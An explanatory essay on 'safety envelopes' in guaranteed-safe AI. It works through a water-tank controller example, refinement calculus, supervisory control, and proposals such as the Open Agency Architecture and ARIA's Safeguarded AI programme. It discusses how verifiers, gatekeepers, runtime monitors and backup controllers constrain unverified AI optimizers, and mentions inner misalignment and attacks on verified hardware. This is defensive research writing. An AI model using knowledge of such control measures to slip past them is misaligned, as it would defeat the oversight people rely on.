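# Safety envelopes in guaranteed-safe AI: verified bounds with free optimization inside them

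## What does it mean to bound behaviour and leave the choice inside the bounds free?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to provide a mathematical guarantee about an AI system's behaviour, not only a record of passed tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier is the trusted component that uses the world model to check the system against the specification and produces evidence that other people can audit. "Safety" here covers whichever requirements of correct behaviour matter most.

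An optimizer, rather than any of these components, makes the system good at its job. It is usually a learned system that chooses actions to improve performance, and nobody has verified its inner workings. One way to combine it with the other components is to work out beforehand which actions are safe in each situation, then let the optimizer take any of them. The rule that lists those actions is a safety envelope.

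Safety envelopes are attractive because proving things about a large neural network is hard, and testing one can miss serious faults, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. An envelope may be far smaller and simpler than the optimizer. If the proof can be about the envelope alone, the optimizer can stay opaque, and its owners can retrain it without redoing the proof.

### A tank with one valve

A water tank makes all of this concrete. Its level, x, must stay between 1 and 9. Each hour a controller sets the inflow, u′, to 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the valve is stiff, so the new setting can be at most one step away from the last one, u. Over the same hour the users of the tank draw off a demand, d, of 0, 1 or 2 units, which the controller does not know in advance. The new level is x + u′ − d. (Tanks are a habit in this field. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) has one that must never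 run dry or overflow, with an inflow switch that has to stay put for three time steps after each change.)

The world model consists of the formula for the new level, the ranges for inflow and demand, and the limit on the valve. The safety specification requires the level to be between 1 and 9 at every hour. It leaves electricity prices, valve wear and the preferred water reserve to the optimizer, which might be a network trained to pump when power is cheap.

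The envelope takes the current level and the last setting and returns a list of the inflows it allows. At level 5 after a setting of 1, the list is 0, 1 and 2, which is everything the valve can reach. At level 7 after a setting of 1, the list excludes 2, even though that inflow would bring the level to at most 9 an hour later. If there were no demand in that hour, the level would reach 9 and the valve could then close only as far as 1, so a second hour without demand would raise the level to 10.

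So an envelope has to account for what happens after the next reading. Even so, the verifier only has to check, for each inflow on each list, that every possible demand leads to a level within bounds and to a new situation whose own list is not empty. If every inflow passes, a controller that starts in a situation with a non-empty list and chooses only from the lists will always have a safe move.

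### Demand and inflow are open in different ways

Computer scientists call a description nondeterministic if it leaves several outcomes or actions open and assigns them no probabilities. The tank has two sources of nondeterminism, the demand and the inflow, and a proof has to treat them differently.

The controller cannot influence demand, which the environment sets, so a guarantee has to hold for demands of 0, 1 and 2, in any order and for as long as the tank runs. It must cover three dry hours in a row even though they are rare. The controller does set the inflow, and may choose any listed value for any reason, such as a price forecast, a tendency learned in training or a coin toss. From level 5 and setting 1, the three listed inflows and three possible demands give nine combinations for the next hour, which ends with the level between 3 and 7. Choosing one inflow leaves three combinations,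 and no controller can reduce these further because they differ only in demand.

A situation is acceptable if *some* inflow is safe against every demand. An envelope guarantees this for *every* inflow it lists, so the optimizer can pick any of them without compromising safety.

In *Refinement Calculus*, Back and von Wright (1997) call the two sorts of choice angelic and demonic. They treat a contract between agents as a game, in which the angel is the agent whose goals matter to the analyst and the demon is the other agent. The demon need not be hostile, but it has its own priorities, so anyone who wants certainty has to prepare for the worst it could do. The roles depend on whose side the analyst takes. For someone programming a client, the server's internal choices are demonic, and the reverse holds for someone programming the server.

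Engineers treat the controller's choices as angelic while they work out the envelope, asking whether it has any safe move left. Once the envelope is in place, the people who depend on the tank should treat the optimizer's choices as demonic and rely on it only to stay on the list. This requires much less of the optimizer than angelic choice would in its original programming sense. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* describes an operator that looks ahead into a program's run and returns a value that lets the run succeed, if there is one. A guarantee that needed such foresight from a learned system would not be worth much.

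The optimizer can be called nondeterministic even if it is a trained network that always returns the same output for the same input. Back and von Wright argue that nondeterminism in computer systems comes basically from hidden information, because an observer who cannot see the reasons for a choice has to treat it as arbitrary, even if something inside the machine determines it completely. The verifier is in that position because it is designed to work without examining how the optimizer chooses.

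The proof also assumes a limit on how much the tank's users draw. If they one day draw 3 units, they exceed that limit and the proof no longer guarantees what follows. Abadi and Lamport make the general point in *Composing Specifications* that a system that interacts with its surroundings will behave properly only if those surroundings do. For example, a circuit built for 0s and 1s may do bizarre things when an input line carries a voltage halfway between. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers all the relevant future effects and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much. For the tank, that means assuming a wider range of demand than anyone expects.

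### Refinement as inclusion

A behaviour of the tank is a complete record of the level, setting and demand at each hour of one possible run. Starting from level 5 and setting 1, the envelope permits many behaviours, one for each sequence of listed inflows and possible demands. A controller for the same tank *refines* the envelope if the set of behaviours it can produce is a subset of those the envelope permits.

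Write B(E) for the behaviours that the envelope permits, B(C) for those that the controller can produce, and P for the set of all behaviours with some property, such as keeping the level between 1 and 9. Then:

1. The controller refines the envelope, so B(C) ⊆ B(E).
2. Every behaviour that the envelope permits has the property, so B(E) ⊆ P.
3. Therefore B(C) ⊆ P: every behaviour of the controller has the property.

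The second line is harder to prove, but engineers only have to prove it once because it doesn't mention the controller. For each new optimizer, they need to prove only the first line. The argument works for any property that can be checked one behaviour at a time. It doesn't cover properties of the whole set of behaviours, such as two different outcomes both remaining possible, because refinement can remove one of those outcomes.

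For the tank, the first line can be checked hour by hour, without comparing endless records. If each inflow is on the list for the current level and the last setting, the envelope permits the whole record. The optimizer can be as complex as we like, because the check ignores its internal workings. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, study the general form of this method, in which a mapping takes the states and steps of a detailed system to states and steps of a simpler one. Here the mapping would discard the network's weights and price forecasts and keep the level and the setting.

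Inclusion alone is slightly too weak a condition, though. The empty set is included in every set, so a "controller" with no behaviours would refine any envelope and have every property. The definition therefore also requires the controller to supply an inflow in every situation it can reach and to accept every demand in the range. Without the second requirement, a designer could "refine" the envelope by assuming that the dry hours never come, which would remove some of the environment's behaviours, and a refinement must not do that.

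Refinement is a looser relation than equivalence. Equivalent code must give the same results as the code it replaces, though it may run faster, whereas two refinements of the same envelope can behave differently. Suppose one controller for the tank always picks the lowest inflow on the list, another always picks the highest, and demand is 1 every hour. Starting from level 5 and setting 1, the first takes the level to 4 and then 3, where it stays, while the second takes it to 6 and then 7, where it stays. Both controllers refine the envelope, so both are guaranteed to keep the level within the range from 1 to 9, but a town that wanted a reserve of water for fires would prefer the second.

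### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than guaranteed-safe AI. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth recommended that programmers start from a specification and develop the code in small steps, each preserving correctness. The steps were often far from trivial, and intuition was an unreliable way to check them. Back's doctoral thesis at Helsinki, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), founded what is now called the refinement calculus, a theory for proving such steps correct. His revision of the thesis, *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (1980), treats refinement as a relation between two descriptions and defines equivalence as refinement in both directions. Because the relation is transitive, a chain of correct steps ensures that the final program refines the original specification.

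According to Back and von Wright, other researchers took little interest until about 1987, when Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris began to publish on the subject. Morgan (1998) made it into a textbook method in *Programming from Specifications*, where he says that a specification may deliberately leave possibilities open. For example, "Make y a square root of x" is a valid specification. If x is 4, the program may return 2 or −2, and the client cannot complain about either. The client can refine the specification by requiring a root that is not negative, which leaves the programmer fewer choices.

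Back and von Wright give an example that is nearly an envelope. Their specification requires a program to set a variable to some value from 0 to 9. A program that sets it to 3, or to any other single value in the range, refines the specification. So does a program that sets it to either 3 or 7 and leaves that choice open.

The calculus also covers inputs for which the original program has no guaranteed result, a case that the tank's definition leaves out. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, compare two short programs. The first halves a number if 2 divides it and takes a third of it if 3 divides it. Given 6, it may do either, and given 7, it fails. The second halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, discarding any remainder, so it always turns 6 into 3 and turns 7 into 2. The second is an acceptable replacement for the first because it satisfies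 every specification that the first satisfies. A refinement may remove options where there were several, and it may also do something sensible where the original had no guaranteed result. The paper also shows that replacing part of a larger program with a refinement of that part refines the whole program, so the owners of a waterworks could replace one verified part without verifying the rest again.

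People still use the calculus for ordinary software. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) applies it to compilers for AI models, which turn a matrix multiplication into machine instructions through several forms, each refining the one before. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) outlines a tool in which a language model selects a refinement law and generates the matching code.

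A safety envelope mainly changes who makes the choice and when. In the classical method, a programmer settles the open questions once and can prove each step before anyone runs the program. The tank's optimizer settles them again every hour, while the water is moving, for reasons that nobody has examined. The inclusion argument holds in both cases, but it doesn't show whether a choice was a good one. Back and von Wright expressly put that question outside the scope of their book. A refinement may be faster, or use less memory, or neither, and the calculus guarantees only that it is still correct.

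## Which guaranteed-safe AI proposals are built this way?

Most proposals for guaranteed-safe AI combine a proof with an unverified optimizer, but they differ in what the optimizer is free to choose and when. The tank's optimizer makes its choices while the tank runs. Other designs let an optimizer search for a complete policy, a rule that fixes what to do in every situation, and check the policy before it runs. Still others use AI only to write software, which then runs without the AI.

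### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It was an early draft of an ambitious plan for an AI system that could help end the "acute risk period" without creating worse dangers. That period is roughly the years in which a badly designed AI might cause a global catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Eric Drexler with a closely related "open agency model", in which separate parts specify a problem, solve it and check the solution.

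Dalrymple's architecture has separate parts for modelling, planning and acting. The first learns a world model from scientific data and finds out what human stakeholders want, the second uses both to plan, and the third acts in real time. Dalrymple cited MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model it has learned, as a precedent, and guessed that it could still beat GPT-4 at Go. But his plan requires a model that people can understand, and nobody trained MuZero's model for that, so he called this part more speculative.

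The plan depends on four hypotheses. One of them, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that developers can train a world model that describes the critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of people can understand all of it, as scientists understand existing science. The model would be "infra-Bayesian", meaning that it would use a convex set of probability distributions where nobody can justify a single one.

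The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is about the specification. It concerns features of finite trajectories, which are courses of events in the world model that last for a limited time. Each feature gives every trajectory a number in (−∞, 0], so 0 is the best possible score. The hypothesis is that there is a set of such features for which all of the following hold:

1. People can understand the features.
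2. If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
3. It is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the features to 0 using scientifically accessible technologies.

Dalrymple added that, for a fixed period after deployment, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, the features would count only the difference its own actions make.

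For the tank, one feature would be enough, defined as minus the greatest distance by which the level strays outside the range from 1 to 9. A run that peaks at 10 scores −1. Every run that stays in range scores 0, whether the level settles at 3 or at 7, so an optimizer can choose among safe runs by other criteria. Dalrymple and colleagues later made boundedness a general requirement, because the pressure to optimize a specification further can stop only if a system can satisfy it completely.

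The hypothesis requires much less than a full statement of human values. The property davidad had in mind limits some of the most important bad outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compared it to the law, which has reduced bad outcomes by drawing increasingly formal lines around some of them.

The two remaining hypotheses concern the verifier and the optimizer. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that developers could train policies and use a formally verified algorithm to bound their performance with high confidence, relative to the world model and the safety conditions. Powerful AI may guide the algorithm's search, but only in ways that affect how much computation the check takes, not whether the answer is correct. The hypothesis also requires that this be possible soon enough for a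 coalition able to carry out the plan to gain by switching to it. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that a time limit on what the policy optimizes can keep it from locking in one particular future. The founding coalition might set this limit at some number of decades.

Dalrymple expected that if any of the four turned out to be false, people would notice before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible for model checking, because nobody would deploy a policy if the algorithm couldn't establish a bound for it. It is less plausible for the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. If the features omit something important, a proof about them will succeed just as easily, and only the people who wrote or reviewed the features could notice the omission.

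The system optimizes freely when it searches for a policy. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to produce policies that do well under various weightings of the stakeholders' preferences. A verified simulator supplies the training with "pessimized rollouts", which are simulated runs of a policy in which the simulator settles whatever the world model leaves open in a way that hurts the policy.

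Suppose a candidate controller for the tank sets the inflow to 2 at level 7 after a setting of 1. If dry hours are rare, ordinary simulations might run for a long time without the level passing 9. A pessimized rollout immediately supplies two dry hours, and the level passes 9. In Dalrymple's design, the simulator finds such runs with a certified branch-and-bound algorithm, which can rule out whole groups of possibilities at once. AI heuristics speed up the search.

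A bargaining solver then works out how much each stakeholder would value each policy and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. For the tank, it might choose between the two controllers that settle at levels 3 and 7. Both are safe, but the fire service would like the larger reserve and people living below the tank might prefer the smaller one. Finally, the stakeholders read reports on the selected policy and on what would probably happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

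The optimizer can propose any policy, and the verifier must bound the behaviour of whichever one is chosen. Verification doesn't require an explanation of why the policy behaves as it does. This is why davidad thought model checking could rule out "inner misalignment", in which training gives a system an unintended goal, at least where the specification covers the resulting behaviour.

Unlike the tank's optimizer, this one makes its main choice before deployment and in front of reviewers. Some decisions are still made after deployment, because the deployed policy works at a high level of abstraction and delegates detailed tasks to other policies with narrow scope and very short time limits. In a March 2024 note, Dalrymple called the draft largely outdated, but he still considered its successor, the Safeguarded AI programme, an open agency architecture.

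### A definition of guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple wrote with Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and twelve others, is less a plan than a definition that several plans can meet. In its formal version, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a guaranteed-safe system as a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩:

- π is a policy. It takes the record of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
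- m is a world model. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- ψ is a safety specification. It gives each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1.
- V is a verifier, an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m).

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For the tank, ψ could be the highest probability, over all possible patterns of demand, that the level ever leaves the range from 1 to 9. The permissible set would then contain only 0. A society that accepted some risk could also permit small positive values. The definition leaves that decision to society, and the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation.

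The definition's preference for a world model that includes too much, or "conservative overapproximation", may rule out safe actions. If the tank's engineers allowed for a demand of 3, the list at level 5 after a setting of 1 would shrink from 0, 1 and 2 to 1 and 2. An inflow of 0 could leave the level at 2. The valve could then open only as far as 1, so another hour with a demand of 3 would bring the level down to 0.

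People are difficult to model, and an accurate model of human behaviour might be impossible to interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, as the tank's model treats demand. The world model would then include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them.

Few applications allow the strongest version of every component, so the paper ranks the options. World models run from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Level 2 is a learned model that developers test by checking whether it gives enough credence to human-made models. Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model formally verified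 to be a sound abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

Specifications range from Level 0 to Level 7. Level 0 has no specification, Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and Level 2 uses instructions in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets. Level 3 uses hand-written formal specifications for limited properties. Level 4 uses logic at the top level but neural networks to connect some human concepts to physical states. At Level 5, an AI system composes the specification from parts that people have audited. Level 6 covers comprehensive safety properties, written by hand, and Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context.

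Verifiers have the longest scale, from 0 to 10. Its lower half consists of increasingly thorough tests, up to automated tools that search inside the system for ways to make it fail. A Level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and a Level 8 verifier also shows how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can include a proof that the probability is 0 in the world model. Level 10 is the same, but with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees require at least Level 8.

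The tank is an easy case by these standards. A hand-made model of a controlled environment can reach Level 4 or 5, the specification is at Level 3, and the proof is at Level 10 because a patient reader could check it. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is far harder, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, and "harm" has no sharp boundary. One system can also mix levels, for example by having a stronger model of its sensors than of the people around it.

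### Whether the definition assumes a free optimizer

The definition doesn't require an unverified optimizer. The policy π is whatever produces the final actions. If a network operates the tank's valve directly, the verifier has to prove something about the network. If a filter blocks every inflow that isn't on the list, π is the network and the filter together, and the proof can treat the network's choice as arbitrary.

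Dalrymple and colleagues accept both arrangements. They take no position on how developers produce the core AI system, and they allow the verifier to check either the system or its output, even if the system is uninterpretable. They come closest to describing an envelope when they compare their approach with "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can't act on the world directly. In guaranteed-safe AI, they write, the verifier must approve any output, which it may do before deployment or while the system runs.

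The examples differ considerably in how much freedom the optimizer has. In one, a language model translates programs from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one in the relevant respects and free of certain kinds of vulnerability. The language model may produce any program that meets the specification, and nobody has to verify the model itself. In another example, a self-driving car has monitors that check during driving whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that maintains a smaller set of safety rules if they don't.

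The specification for a medical diagnosis system requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations. A household robot has to clean rooms and organize belongings as well as avoid harming anyone. Both specifications include most of the job, so the verifier would have to certify that the system does the job well, whereas the proof for the tank doesn't cover the price of electricity.

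Other guaranteed-safe AI systems have no unverified optimizer when they act. An automated planner can build plans that reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification by construction. The paper also includes Bengio's proposal to learn a probability distribution over world models and use it to estimate the risk of harm. "Guaranteed safe" therefore describes the evidence for a system's safety, and a safety envelope is one way to get that evidence.

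### ARIA's first plan

Dalrymple put a version of the plan into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds research. As director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, he published a first thesis in February 2024. In the revised text, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he aimed to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

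The central idea was a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only with a checked safety guarantee. It had three AI components. One would help people write the world model and the specifications, another would search for proofs, and the last would adapt a powerful AI model into a network that is easier to verify. The proof searcher could remain opaque because a formally verified proof checker would examine its proofs. The world model had no such check, so teams of people would have to audit it.

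The gatekeeper's last component was meant to make the network itself easier to verify, so the gatekeeper would do more than constrain an arbitrary network from outside. The thesis also allowed for designs closer to an envelope, mainly in its plans for policy training. Dalrymple wanted a policy that performs well in typical situations and has safety guarantees over a limited period. If verification of that policy failed, the system would switch to a "backup" policy, which would perform less well but satisfy the specification in more situations.

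The thesis presents two ways to do this and doesn't commit the programme to either. One is to put a fast verifier inside the running system to check decisions as they arise, which would help when checking every possible case beforehand would take exponential computation. The other is to use the verifier during training as well, so that the learning policy chooses only from actions the verifier would accept.

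In a separate strand, Dalrymple planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, bargain over competing objectives and decide whether to deploy a system. He thought this necessary because a method for making AI obey any specification would work equally well for specifications that ignored some of the people they affected. He also wanted the machine-learning work to take place in a secure environment, since success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse.

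The specifications could compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. One example in the thesis bounds the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. During the programme, specifications would focus on harm that might come from within the controlled system.

A hope about international politics motivated this work. Dalrymple thought rival developers might find it rational to commit to this approach together if researchers came to agree that gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe to use in less than 15 years, and could meanwhile provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. His game-theoretic argument depends on simplified assumptions about what the developers want, and the programme never got as far as testing it.

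By April 2025 the programme had nine research teams preparing applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

### The change of course

Late in 2025 ARIA moved away from the machine-learning strand, which it later cancelled. According to the archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the strand would have given £18 million to a non-profit organization with strong governance and security, after a first phase in which up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals. The organization would have trained the high-performance policies and their backups.

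Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director from Dalrymple, who became a technical advisor. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to faster-than-expected AI progress. The £18 million went to the tooling strand, which is building open-source software for AI agents to produce and check formal models and proofs. ARIA had concluded that better tools would achieve more than specialized AI systems designed to use them.

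In the thesis, Ammann also writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now aims to improve society's resilience instead. ARIA's official programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper reduces the danger only from AI systems whose owners use one, but verified infrastructure still offers some protection against the others.

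The programme therefore turned to cybersecurity. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Proofs for larger systems have taken too much work, but Ammann expects AI to change that. ARIA argues in its call for proposals that AI is making vulnerabilities much easier to find and exploit, and that attackers already have the advantage because a single unsecured entry point is enough to let them in.

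ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which will share £22 million. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call is open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists the next deadline as 31 October 2026 and the award as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under explicit assumptions about what an attacker can do. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break each system.

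A free optimizer inside verified bounds remains a possible later application. For physical systems such as energy networks, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller "whose composite behaviour is certified against safety, robustness, and performance specifications". If the certificate covers the combination, the main controller may not need to be verified on its own. But the certificate would also cover performance, so this controller might have less freedom than the tank's controller. The thesis also mentions planning tools that give people recommendations with checkable guarantees, which would leave the final decision to a person.

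ARIA cancelled the second phase of its call for cyber-physical applications, but existing projects could run to their scheduled end. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. It may still build a controller of this kind, but its current work is mostly on verified software.

### Untrusted AI as a programmer

When AI writes verified software, the free choice comes much earlier. Many programs may satisfy a specification, and the AI can propose any of them. Once a program passes the check, it can run without the AI. This is close to the classical refinement of Back and Morgan, except that an untrusted machine replaces the programmer.

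Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a far-reaching version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Dalrymple and colleagues, including both of them, describe it as replacing neural networks with ordinary software that a verifier can check, either throughout a deployed system or in its key parts. AI could write that software directly, or developers could train a network, use automated tools to work out what algorithm it has learned, and turn the algorithm into verifiable code.

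For the tank, developers might train a network to pump when power is cheap, then extract a short program that does roughly the same thing. The AI would have to prove that the program chooses only listed inflows. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, and that they need to understand only the checker, not the proof or the system it concerns.

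Software that meets its specification can still fail because of the hardware it runs on, and attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want specifications that extend down to the physical level. Relatively simple devices, such as sensors, memory and microprocessors, would come with proofs based on physics and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these devices into larger systems and build each system's proof from those of its components. The ideal world model for this would be a verified abstraction of the laws of physics, Level 4 on the scale for world models, but building and checking one would take enormous amounts of computation.

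Smaller pieces would be useful sooner, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in a given area or for a limited time. A device might erase its private keys if it detects tampering. These specifications are comparatively easy to write because, like the tank's water-level limits, they rule out only a few well-defined events.

The harder part is replacing a capable network. In discussing attempts to extract interpretable policies from opaque systems, Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. The code that Tegmark and Omohundro want to distil from networks could be similarly complex. An envelope avoids this problem by leaving the complex policy unverified, but an untrusted system then keeps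 making choices for as long as it runs.

| Proposal | What the verifier checks | What stays unverified | Where the specification comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture (2022) | Behaviour of a candidate policy in the world model | The training that finds policies; the AI heuristics that speed up the check | Stakeholders, with AI help in expressing their wishes formally |
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) | The AI system or its output | Possibly the whole core system, if the check covers its output | Ideally, collective deliberation about risk |
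| Safeguarded AI, first thesis (2024) | A policy trained for verifiability, or its decisions at run time | The AI that searches for proofs; in the run-time option, also the high-performance policy | Domain experts and affected groups, with AI help |
| Safeguarded AI, version 2.0 (2026) | Software and hardware now; possibly a main controller, monitor and backup as one system later | The AI agents that write code and proofs; possibly the main controller on its own | Project teams' security properties and threat models; wider deliberation for acceptable risks |
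| *Provably safe systems* (2023) | Code and devices, down to the physical level | The AI that writes the code and finds the proofs | A hierarchy of requirements, from simple devices up to whole systems |

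## How is the permitted set computed from a world model?

Suppose a world model has finitely many states, and the specification says only that the system must never leave a certain set of them. A short algorithm then produces the envelope. It starts with every acceptable state and deletes those in which no action is safe. Each deletion can make other states unsafe, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes:

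1. Let W₀ be the set of all states that the specification accepts.
2. Form Wₖ₊₁ by keeping each state in Wₖ that has at least one action for which *every* possible next state is in Wₖ. Delete the rest.
3. When a pass deletes nothing, stop, and call the remaining set W.
4. For each state in W, list the actions for which every possible next state is in W.

The algorithm must eventually stop, because it only deletes states and there are finitely many of them. Step 2 looks for one good action but considers all of its outcomes, because the environment determines which one occurs.

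### The tank's permitted moves

A state of the tank is a pair (x, u), where x is the current level and u is the last setting. There are nine acceptable levels and four settings, so the algorithm starts from 36 states. An inflow of u′ takes the level to x + u′ − 2, x + u′ − 1 or x + u′, depending on demand.

The first pass deletes four states. At (1,0), the valve can open only to 1, so a demand of 2 would leave the tank at level 0. At (9,2), it can close only to 1, so an hour without demand would raise the level to 10. At (8,3) and (9,3), it can close only to 2, so an hour without demand would raise the level to 10 and 11 respectively.

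The second pass deletes (7,3). This state survived the first pass because the valve can close to 2, which keeps the next level at 9 or below. But a dry hour would now lead to (9,2), which is no longer in the set. A third pass finds nothing more to delete, so 31 states remain. These are the inflows the envelope lists in each of them, with a dash for the deleted states:

| Last setting | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
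|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |

Throughout the table, the envelope permits an inflow of 0 at levels 4 to 9, 1 at levels 2 to 8, 2 at levels 1 to 6 and 3 at levels 1 to 3, as long as the valve can reach that inflow from its last setting. In ten of the 31 states, the envelope permits only one inflow, so the optimizer has no choice. In the other 21, it has two or three options.

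Control engineers developed the theory behind this, called supervisory control, in the 1980s. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham describe the process to be controlled as a generator of a formal language, which is a set of event sequences. A supervisor can prevent some events but not others, much as the tank's controller can close the valve but cannot stop people drawing water. A language is "controllable" if no event that the supervisor cannot prevent can take the process out of it. To find out whether a suitable supervisor exists, an engineer looks for the largest controllable language inside the legal language.

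In a companion paper, *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge show that this largest language is a fixed point of the deletion step, so applying the step to it changes nothing. For regular languages, which a machine with finitely many states can recognize, repeating the step reaches it after finitely many rounds. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* lists computer operating systems as one application.

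Computer scientists usually present the same calculation as a safety game between a controller and its environment, in which the controller wins if the play never enters a bad state. W is then the controller's winning region.

### Why no safe envelope permits more

For a "never leave this set" specification, the computed envelope is the most permissive one possible, because every controller that meets the specification in the world model chooses only from the actions the envelope lists.

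The environment can force a violation within k steps from any state that pass k deleted. In a state deleted by the first pass, every action has some outcome that breaks the specification immediately. In a state deleted by the second pass, every action has some outcome that either breaks the specification or leads to a state the first pass deleted. At (7,3), for example, two dry hours are enough to force a violation. A safe controller therefore never takes an action that could lead to a deleted state, and the lists contain every other action.

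*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves this for safety games in general and shows that the most permissive strategy needs no memory. For the tank, this means the controller can determine the list from the current level and last setting alone.

However, "most permissive" is relative to the world model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* makes this precise for its own envelope, a shield attached to a learning system. The shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action would create a real chance of a violation whatever the learner did next. The action may not carry that risk in the actual environment.

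The hot-water tank in that paper holds up to 100 litres. Its model has an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, an inflow of 1 to 2. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the water level is above 93, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, in which time up to 6 litres could flow in and none out.

The controller also wins the game if the tank ever behaves in a way the model rules out. This convention is sensible for computing the lists, because no controller could win against an environment without limits. But it means the computation doesn't look for safe actions for when the tank departs from the model.

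### Goals that must be reached eventually

The argument depends on the word "never". Suppose the engineers also want the stiff valve to move at least once, so that it doesn't seize. If the valve is set to 1, the table lists some other inflow at every level, so the controller can always move the valve within the hour. It can also wait, and it achieves the goal whether it leaves the valve at 1 for up to an hour or up to a hundred hours before moving it.

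An envelope that permitted all of these controllers would have to keep 1 on the list for any number of hours. If demand were 1 every hour, the level would never change, and the optimizer could put off the move forever without leaving the list. An envelope that guarantees the move must therefore limit the delay. Whatever limit the engineers choose, they could have allowed one more hour, so no envelope is the most permissive.

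Bernet and colleagues show that this holds in general. Any game with a most permissive winning strategy is essentially a safety game, because relabelling its positions turns it into a safety game with the same most permissive strategy. Their proof uses the same idea as the valve example, that a strategy which permits every finite beginning of a losing run also permits the run itself.

They therefore aim for a slightly weaker strategy, one that permits everything any successful *memoryless* controller might do. They use counters to turn the original goal into a safety specification. For the valve, the counter would allow at most nine hourly readings at a setting of 1 before the move, one for each level. A memoryless controller that left the valve alone twice at the same level would do so every time that level came up, and steady demand could keep it waiting forever.

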